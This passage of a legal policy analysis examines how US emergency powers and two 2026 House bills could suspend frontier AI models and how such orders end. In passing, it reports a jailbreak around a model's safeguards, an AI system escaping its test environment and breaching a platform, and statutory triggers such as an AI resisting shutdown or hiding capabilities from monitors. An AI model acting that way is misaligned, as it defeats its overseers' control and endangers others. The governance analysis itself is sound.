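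They think elections, public opinion and a president's need to be believed restrain him more effectively than statutes do. For example, a president who wants the public to trust his account of a danger may appoint people from the other party or invite an outside inquiry. Vermeule also argued in 2006 that Ackerman's proposal is self-defeating, because legislators who panic as Ackerman fears would be unlikely to adopt his rules or keep to them.

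Congress's record supports part of this. For decades it ignored its duty to review emergencies every six months. Some of the state and foreign evidence also supports it, since the British and French legislatures kept approving what their governments wanted.

But the veto was often the obstacle to ending emergencies that members seriously disputed. In 2019 both chambers considered the border emergency within a month and voted to end it, with 12 Republican senators opposing a president of their own party. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, the House's opposition alone would have been enough for the emergency to lapse on 17 March 2019. Instead, it lasted until January 2021, when it ended because of political limits.

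The COVID-19 votes are less certain evidence. In March 2022, the Senate voted against the emergency by a one-vote majority. If that majority had also refused to approve continuing it, the emergency would have ended about 13 months earlier. But five senators were absent, and some who voted may have done so more freely because they expected the House to ignore the result.

An approval requirement would also change what happens when legislators avoid a decision, the behaviour Posner and Vermeule describe best. When House leaders suspended the deadlines in 2021 and 2025, they both spared their members a difficult vote and helped the president. If emergencies lapsed without approval, they could do only one of these. The votes on record therefore support Ackerman's basic idea, a short period followed by compulsory approval, more than they support relying on political limits alone. They give much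 less support to his higher thresholds, which would have let a fifth of either chamber end an emergency at the height of a pandemic.

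## Which emergency powers over AI already exist, and what ends them?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used ordinary export control law to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, the US government's first shutdown of a frontier model. The order had no end date. Requiring Congress to approve national emergencies would not have affected it, because nobody declared an emergency. Export control law is not strictly an emergency power, since it doesn't require a finding that an emergency exists, but it had the same effect here. The government could also try to restrict a model, or the chips it runs on, under IEEPA, the Defense Production Act or section 706 of the Communications Act. Only some of these powers require a declaration.

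### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm that Friday. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported on it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off that night for everyone,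 including Americans.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed only minor, previously known flaws. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one piece of attack code Fable had written. Those were Anthropic's own tests, and the government has not published its evidence.

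On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. DW reported that Lutnick linked the withdrawal to the company's commitments, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude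 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

The open-ended order probably strengthened the government's position in these talks. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, and each day offline hurt the company, while Commerce lost very little by keeping the order in force.

### The legal basis for the order

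The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets Commerce require licences to export goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first is in the Act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is in its regulations and lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

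Exporters call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without the public comment that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce can send one when an official judges the risk of diversion unacceptable, without a presidential declaration, and does not have to publish it. Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

ECRA probably does not cover people who merely use a model. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule fits model weights fairly well, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But an ordinary user only sends prompts and gets answers, without ever receiving the weights.

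Commerce's earlier positions count against it here. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The deemed export rule also excludes compiled software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that members thought existing law didn't cover it.

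The government could argue that access to a model amounts to release, because foreign laboratories can copy the model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Rozenshtein suggests that a dangerous answer, such as working attack code, may itself be controlled technology. This argument seems better, but it would support restrictions on particular answers more easily than a ban on every foreign user. The military intelligence rule also applies to particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered citizens of every foreign country, including allies.

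Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, before Bloomberg published the letter. Based on the letter's text, Commerce seems to have had a reasonable case for keeping the weights from foreign nationals, but a much weaker one for excluding foreign users, the restriction that forced the shutdown.

### What Congress was told

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They knew of the order from public accounts and conversations with experts. They asked which laws the department relied on and whether it had followed the interagency review and public notice process that ECRA requires for emerging technologies. They also asked what evidence it had of a military intelligence risk, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, what criteria would lead it to lift the order, and who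 would decide. They requested answers by 26 June.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, testified at a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none for this kind of letter (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that another part of Commerce assesses frontier models. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies.

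The duties to notify Congress and publish the legal basis, which come with a declared national emergency, did not apply to Lutnick's letter.

### What could have ended the order

If Lutnick had not withdrawn the order, it could have continued indefinitely, because neither ECRA nor the letter had an expiry date. Anthropic could have applied for licences, but the department that imposed the restriction would have decided whether to grant them.

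Congress could not have used a termination resolution under the NEA, because those resolutions end declared emergencies and none had been declared for Lutnick's order. Presidents have kept an emergency in force since 2001 to support export controls, but ending it would probably not have lifted the order, because Lutnick relied on the 2018 Act. Congress could have passed a law cancelling the order, but the president could have vetoed it, and no expedited procedure would have guaranteed a vote. The Congressional Review Act provides a fast way to overturn agency rules, but it excludes rules that apply only to particular parties, as a letter to one company appears to do.

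Even with a declaration, the NEA's 36-day timetable could have run for twice as long as the order did.

The other way to end the order was through a court. Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the order went beyond both ECRA and IEEPA. ECRA makes such a suit harder because it exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. That leaves narrower arguments, mainly that officials acted outside their statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

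Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the judge probably had nothing left to set aside. Legion could reply that the department might issue a similar order again. Lutnick's letter of 26 June would support that argument, because in it he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

Anthropic had more success in court over a different measure. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to supply a model without limits on its use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A judge temporarily blocked the label and ruled against the government in August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A narrower case was still pending in an appeals court. Judges can protect an AI company from the executive, but a final ruling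 took about six months. A temporary block would matter most to a developer whose model was offline.

### IEEPA

Presidents already use IEEPA to restrict some dealings in AI. In August 2023 President Biden declared an emergency over rival countries' progress in sensitive technologies, and the Treasury used that declaration to limit American investment in Chinese AI companies. Sanctions on Russia also cover certain cloud-based services. After declaring a suitable emergency, a president could bar a developer from serving a hostile government, named companies or possibly everyone in a country, and could block sales of AI chips to them.

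IEEPA would have been a poor basis for the June order, as Harvard Law Review's essay argues. The statute doesn't allow the president to restrict "informational materials", which include publications and films and may well include a model's answers. The most relevant existing emergency, declared in 2019 over information and communications technology, was aimed at imports from foreign adversaries. The president could declare a new emergency about AI, but the threat would still have to come substantially from abroad, and the transactions he restricted would have to be ones in which foreigners had an interest.

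An American using an American model at home involves no foreign interest, so IEEPA as written cannot reach most of a US developer's domestic customers. The June case suggests that this limit may give them little protection. If the hypothetical company Northgate could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, an IEEPA order covering the foreign users would take its model, Heron, offline for everyone.

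An order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) generally ends when the declared emergency ends. Courts can also strike down an order that goes beyond the statute, as the Supreme Court did with the tariffs imposed under IEEPA.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) mainly lets the president make companies supply goods and services. He can require them to fill government contracts ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities, whenever he considers this necessary for national defence. He does not have to declare an emergency, and the statute defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious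 disruption.

Presidents have recently used the Act on issues as varied as COVID-19, the war in Ukraine, clean energy and mineral production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that the Act has become a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy.

Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a president could require a chip maker to fill the Pentagon's orders first, or a developer to give federal agencies priority access to a model. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on training their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

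The Act is poorly suited to a shutdown. The president might try to allocate so much of Northgate's computing capacity to hospital defences that Heron had none left, but he would have to justify this as a way to get supplies the country needed. He also cannot requisition the company's data centres under the Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense records that Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with the powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and consumer credit.

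Most of the surviving powers in the Defense Production Act have an expiry date, which Congress has extended at least 53 times. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. In the annual defence law of December 2025, Congress set the expiry date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

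The Defense Production Act (DPA) has since been extended, probably to 11 December 2026. Trump signed a temporary funding law on 2 September 2026 that keeps the government open until that date, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft dated 2 August included an extension of the DPA, alongside extensions of other laws to 11 December. A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the DPA for five years.

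This deadline gives each chamber some leverage, but it covers nearly the whole Act, including routine weapons contracts, so a chamber that objected to one AI order would have to threaten everything the deadline covers. The Act sets no general time limit on individual orders. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed a one-year limit on control of civilian markets, with an extension of up to 180 days if the president personally reported to Congress that the control was essential.

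### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of communications facilities, with separate rules for radio and wire communications. No president has used it to shut off internet services.

The President can close radio stations, or suspend the rules that apply to them, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency. The power over wire communication requires a proclamation of war or a threat of war. It includes closing a facility, removing its equipment, or letting a government department run it if the owner is compensated.

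Users reach frontier models in data centres mostly through cables, so the wire power is the more relevant one. The Act's definition of wire communication includes facilities and services "incidental to" transmission, which a president could cite to justify disconnecting the data centre that runs Heron. However, Congress wrote the provision for telephones and telegraphs, and a court might well refuse to treat computing as incidental to sending messages. Cutting the cables would also disconnect every other customer in the building, and Northgate could still run Heron elsewhere because it would have the weights.

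The wire power lasts until six months after the war or threat of war ends, or until an earlier date that Congress sets by concurrent resolution. Congress added this legislative veto in 1942 and never replaced it after *Chadha*, so a court would probably strike down the veto and leave the president's power in place. The power would then last until six months after the war or threat of war ended, and the president would be the first to judge when a "threat of war" was over.

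The radio power has no time limit of its own, since the president may suspend the rules "for such time as he may see fit". If he relied on a national emergency, the National Emergencies Act's annual expiry and congressional termination vote would apply. It is less clear that they would apply if he had proclaimed only a threat of war.

| Authority | Declaration needed | Expiry of statute | Expiry of order | Role of Congress | Court review |
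|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA "is informed" letter | No; Commerce finds a risk | None | None, unless Commerce sets one | Can pass a law, subject to veto | Narrow; most ordinary challenges excluded |
| IEEPA | Yes, over a foreign threat | None | Generally ends with the emergency | Termination resolution, subject to veto | Whether the order fits the statute and the Constitution |
| DPA priorities and allocations | No; president judges defence needs | Apparently 11 December 2026 | No general limit | Must renew the Act | Possible, but judges tend to defer on defence needs |
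| Section 706, radio | Yes; several grounds, including national emergency | None | When the president chooses, or with a declared national emergency | Termination resolution if the NEA applies | Untested for AI |
| Section 706, wire | Yes; war or threat of war | None | Six months after the war or threat ends | Concurrent resolution, probably invalid | Untested for AI |

### Review before release

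The government can also influence a model's release date without giving the developer an order. On 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would also get it early.

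Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's framework is voluntary only in name. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users who had expected open access. A broad release followed in July, after the administration reportedly approved it. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The paper argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet and when the public may use it, though Congress never gave them that power and nobody outside can check how they use it.

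The government's answer is that nothing in the relevant section of the executive order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Sacks's account of the June dispute partly supports this. He presented the export order as a last resort against a company that would not fix a dangerous flaw, so on his account it was not a punishment for releasing a model without permission.

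Other officials have undermined that answer. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if the companies do not follow the order's pathway. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. After these statements, a developer would be unwise to treat an official request as optional.

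The arrangement gives developers less certainty than a licensing system would, because a licence normally sets out what a company may do and on what terms the government can withdraw it. Anthropic said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the Commerce Department restricted the model three days after its release.

Informal review is also harder to end than any of the statutory powers. A president can revoke the executive order, but officials could still make requests without it. Congress has no emergency to terminate and no statute it can let lapse, and a developer that agrees to wait may have no order to challenge in court. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to be open to judicial review, and perhaps to a congressional override, whichever authority the government uses. Even then, if officials asked Northgate to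 delay Heron's successor and the company agreed, there might be no formal restriction for a court or Congress to lift.

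## How would the AI bills of 2026 end an emergency order?

Two House bills introduced on 23 July 2026 would give officials an express power to suspend a frontier model, so they would no longer have to rely on export law as they did in June. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce, and its orders would expire. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but its orders would last until the Secretary withdrew them or a court set them aside. Neither bill would require a declaration of emergency or give Congress a vote on the order.

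### The danger that justifies an order

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The section applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An order can cover public access, the company's internal use, and further development.

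A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

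The bill defines "imminent" loosely. The risk must be "present or impending", but the harm need not be close. A model that could help someone build a weapon might therefore count as an imminent risk today, even if nobody is likely to try for a year. A court could insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but the Secretary would have a good textual argument for the broader one. The test also leaves out the model's benefits, which the bill's routine assessments weigh against the model's risks.

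The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors. An assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

### From the first order to day 135

The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of the risk. The developer normally gets notice first and a chance to fix the problem and respond, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent to wait. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The final order that may replace it lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that gives the facts and main reasons behind it.

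Suppose the Secretary uses this power on 3 March 2028 to serve Northgate, the invented company, with a provisional order that takes its model, Heron, offline. Northgate has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. The table shows what happens if the Secretary uses all the time allowed and later renews the order once.

| Step | Northgate asks for a hearing on day 10 | Northgate asks on day 1 |
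|---|---|---|
| Provisional order takes effect | Day 0 (3 March) | Day 0 (3 March) |
| Hearing decision due | Day 40 (12 April) | Day 31 (3 April) |
| Last day to issue a final order | Day 45 (17 April) | Day 38 (10 April) |
| Final order lapses | Day 135 (16 July) | Day 128 (9 July) |
| First renewal lapses | Day 225 (14 October) | Day 218 (7 October) |

The dates differ because a provisional order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. If Northgate waits until day 10 to request a hearing, the seven days would end on day 47, so the 45-day limit applies. A request on day 1 ends the order a week earlier. If the Secretary takes the full 30 days, a request on day 8 or later doesn't shorten the order.

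If Northgate doesn't ask for a hearing, the Secretary can issue the final order once the 10 days are over. An order issued on day 11 would lapse on day 101. This could even suit the company, because it cannot ask a court to review the evidence until there is a final order.

Missed deadlines benefit the developer. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is still in effect and, if the developer asked for a hearing, only after deciding the matter. If the Secretary had not decided by day 45, Heron could go back online.

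The bill also forbids the Secretary to issue a second provisional order against the same or substantially similar activity unless it rests on materially different facts. Wisconsin's governor prolonged a COVID-19 emergency for months by issuing new declarations before a court stopped him, and this clause would give Northgate a clear argument against the same tactic. But it would also apply if an official had merely missed a deadline and Heron was as dangerous as before. The Secretary would then need new facts, or Congress would have to pass a law.

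### Renewals

The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, and the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. Each renewal requires a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". Three renewals would keep Heron offline for more than a year after the provisional order.

As with a declared national emergency, the official who wants to continue the measure also renews it. But here the Secretary must publish a written finding and explain any redactions, and the developer can challenge each renewal in court. Presidents have renewed the 1979 Iran emergency with the same sentence year after year. If the Secretary did that with Heron, Northgate could argue that there was no new finding.

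The order may still not end. Unlike an attack on a hospital, a model's ability to help with one lasts as long as the model exists, unless the developer can remove that ability or block its use. The Secretary could reassess Heron every 90 days and honestly find the same danger. Northgate would also get no second hearing. At the first, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. At a renewal, Northgate can only apply to have the order lifted or go to court.

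The power to issue orders has no expiry date, so Congress would not get the periodic leverage it had over the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers.

### When the Secretary must lift an order

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action the developer could take to remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind the order, wholly or in part, once those conditions are met or the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk.

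Section 8 would have changed the negotiations over Anthropic's models in June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to name his conditions at the start. He could still have asked the company for early access to future models and other commitments, but he would have had to lift the order once the company's new filter had removed the danger, even if the company had not agreed to those requests.

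Northgate could apply for rescission at any time, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer in writing. The bill specifies no consequence for a late answer. It lets the Secretary summarily reject a repeat application that offers no substantial new facts.

The Secretary can avoid some of these disputes by writing a conditional order. Section 8 allows a restriction that depends on whether specified safeguards are present. If the order barred Northgate from running Heron without a certain filter, the company could install the filter and resume running Heron without waiting for an official to rescind the order.

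An order can also be narrower than a shutdown, covering only particular users, purposes or means of access. The Secretary could suspend Heron for the public, for example, while hospital security teams continued to use it. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs, which would stop Northgate from releasing a copy under another name.

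### What a court could review

No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except to hear claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. Northgate might therefore wait 45 days before a judge could consider whether the evidence was sound.

If the provisional order lapsed or the Secretary withdrew it first, there might be no review. Commerce's order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and under this bill an official could impose and lift an order of that length with little risk of a ruling. An official could therefore use a short shutdown to punish a company for criticising the government. The company would surely argue that this violated its right to free speech, but it would be challenging one order and not the law behind it, so its claim might fall outside the exception. A court might still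 hear the claim, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims altogether.

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as it can. The order stays in effect during the case unless the court decides otherwise. The court can set it aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", the usual standard for agency decisions. Under that standard, judges ask whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its decision, rather than deciding for themselves whether the model is dangerous. They would probably defer a good deal to the Secretary on a technical question with classified evidence.

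One reason to keep judges out at first is that a court might suspend an order on day 2, before anyone had tested the model properly, and put a dangerous system back online. The bill relies on the hearing to guard against abuse, but the Secretary who issued the order, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would conduct it. A better compromise might be to let a court review the evidence after a week or two while the order stays in force.

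### Notice to Congress

The Secretary must send a copy of each order to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers within three days of issuing or renewing it, along with the reasons and any technical assessment. The committees also get notice within seven days of an order ending, and a report on all uses of the power at least every six months.

This improves on June, when four House members had to write to Lutnick to ask which laws he had relied on. It matters most during the provisional stage, because the Secretary doesn't have to publish provisional orders. For up to 45 days, the committees might be the only outsiders who have the government's official reasons, and some of those reasons could be in a classified annex.

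But the committees could do little with them, because the bill contains no termination resolution or expedited procedure. Because the Secretary needs no declaration, neither the NEA's procedure nor the general bills requiring Congress to approve national emergencies would cover these orders.

Congress could lift the suspension by passing an ordinary law, which the president could veto. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats when the new Congress meets, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). To override a veto at full attendance, Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

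### Closing the other routes

Under its exclusivity clause, section 8 is the only lawful way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws could not authorise such a restriction unless they expressly mentioned section 8. If officials used another route, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

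Without the exclusivity clause, the expiry dates would offer little protection. Presidents declared emergencies under IEEPA to keep export controls in force for decades after the underlying statute expired. If Heron's suspension lapsed on 16 July, the president could try to do the same, and the clause is the bill's main defence against that.

Section 8's requirement of an express reference would also rule out an argument made in the surveillance disputes. In 1978 Congress made its foreign intelligence and criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means of wiretapping inside the United States. After the attacks of 11 September, the Bush administration wiretapped without warrants and later argued that Congress had allowed this by authorising military force against those responsible. Under section 8, a general grant of power like that authorisation would not be enough.

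The clause's weak point is its dependence on the official's reason for acting. It covers an action taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter to Anthropic, and a future Secretary could claim that an order was about foreign access to technology rather than catastrophic risk. The developer would have to prove otherwise, perhaps with internal documents or officials' public statements.

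The clause also leaves other laws available for smaller dangers. Suppose officials feared that Heron might cause $500 million in damage, half the amount section 8 requires. They could not use section 8, but they could still try an export control letter. Such a letter needs no expiry date, hearing or notice to Congress, so the shutdown could last longer than one ordered under section 8 for a greater danger.

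The clause is even harder to enforce against informal pressure. It covers any action with the purpose or effect of "conditioning" a model's deployment, which could include an official request to delay a release, but a company that agrees to wait has little reason to sue.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop their systems, cut off users or shut down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, could order companies to take these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence.

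The Secretary can issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
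- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and may range from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights, so a shutdown could be reversed.

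Nothing in the bill makes the order end. It has no expiry date, no renewal test and no duty to lift the order when the danger has passed. This is partly because the trigger is an incident rather than a risk, and the incident will still have happened after the risk is gone. The order must be proportionate, but the Secretary never has to check this again, even though a full shutdown that was proportionate in March may be excessive by December.

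The appeal process doesn't fill that gap either. Northgate would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

If the Secretary issued an order against Heron on 3 March, the deadline to challenge it in court would be 2 May. A judge could then decide whether the order was justified when the Secretary issued it. If Northgate fixed the fault in August, the bill would give it no way to challenge the continued shutdown. It could ask the department again, but the department would not have to reply.

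In the first weeks, though, the AI Kill Switch Act protects a developer more than the FRONTIER Act does. It doesn't appear to make Northgate wait for the Secretary's answer before going to court, whereas section 8 of the FRONTIER Act could prevent a judge from seeing the evidence until day 45. But the AI Kill Switch Act sets no standard for the court to apply and doesn't require it to act quickly.

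The Secretary must report to Congress "upon" an order, describing the incident, the action ordered and the company. The bill sets no deadline for the report and requires no later ones, so Congress might not learn whether the order was still in force a year later. Because the bill has no exclusivity clause, the Commerce Department could also keep using export law against the same model.

#### Would it cover the incidents that inspired it?

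*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites two incidents that the sponsors want the bill to address. One is the June order, for which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". In the other, an OpenAI system escaped its testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Broadband Breakfast pointed out a problem with the second. The breach began during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model, while the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that companies offer to others. A supporter could reply that a model is no longer in a test once it has broken out and attacked a real company. That seems reasonable for the testing exclusion, but it doesn't overcome the exclusion of systems that companies don't offer to others.

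The June case also fits the bill poorly. Nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a refusal to shut down after the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Officials might have argued that a model that ignores its developer's safety rules is out of control. But the bill also covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and Fable 5 was three days old. Unless the Secretary counted it as the same technology as Anthropic's earlier models, or changed the definition by rule, Anthropic could have argued that the order was invalid.

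A revenue test makes some sense for a rule about maintaining shutdown equipment, because it spares small firms the cost, but much less as a limit on emergency orders, since a new model may be dangerous on its first day. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because its emergency orders apply to any developer that has trained a large enough model, regardless of revenue, and cover internal use.

### The argument over the two powers

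Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that no current law guarantees that someone can stop a powerful AI system when it goes wrong. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for addressing this "before a crisis forces the question". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects the bill to help the industry, because customers will trust systems that a developer can control and buy them for more demanding work. The Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, also presents the bill as compatible with continued progress in AI.

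These are good arguments for requiring companies to build an off switch, but they are less useful for deciding who should be able to order its use, and for how long. The same is true of the poll that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu cites, in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Someone could favour that capability and still object to a government order with no end date.

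Lieu makes a stronger point about the order itself, which is that the government should have "clear authority and process". After June, it is hard to deny that the existing process is unclear, and a statute written for this purpose could help both officials and developers. But the AI Kill Switch Act gives the government much more authority than process, and the FRONTIER Act comes closer to what Lieu describes.

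One argument against an expiry date is that an official shouldn't have to meet a deadline to keep a model offline after it has already killed people, and a lapse caused by a clerical mistake could be disastrous. Orders under the FRONTIER Act carry that risk, but the Secretary can renew them with a written finding, which is a small burden if the danger is real. A missed deadline is dangerous mainly because of the ban on issuing a new order based on the same facts, and Congress could soften that rule while keeping expiry dates.

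Public debate over the FRONTIER Act has focused more on its effect on state laws than on emergency orders. Its main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, promises developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers over risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also wants a single national standard. But when discussing a White House proposal for AI legislation in March, he warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", Broadband Breakfast reported. Among the order powers, section 8 would best meet his test, because it can restrict particular users or uses and requires a current finding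 of danger.

The Center for American Progress wanted judicial review of any restriction on a model and perhaps a congressional override, but neither bill fully provides this. The FRONTIER Act delays review, the AI Kill Switch Act allows only 60 days to seek it, and neither includes an override.

Others think both bills come too late in the process. Connor Leahy of ControlAI supports the AI Kill Switch Act as a first step but wants more done about the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Some propose stopping development in advance, because an order issued after an incident is of little use if the first incident is the catastrophe.

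### Bans, pauses and testing

The most far-reaching of these bills is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Sanders's office announced it on 3 September, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, as a permanent ban on superintelligent AI with a temporary pause on other advanced AI development.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal regulator "is up and running" and has established rules and a process for reviewing models. It would therefore have no fixed end date, and whoever ran the regulator would largely control when it ended. A president could prolong the pause by leaving the agency short of staff, or shorten it by rushing out weak rules.

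The permanent ban would end only if Congress repealed it, so the definition of superintelligence matters a great deal. One version covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A developer whose model met that definition would need Congress to lift the ban, while the developer of a slightly weaker model would only have to wait for the regulator.

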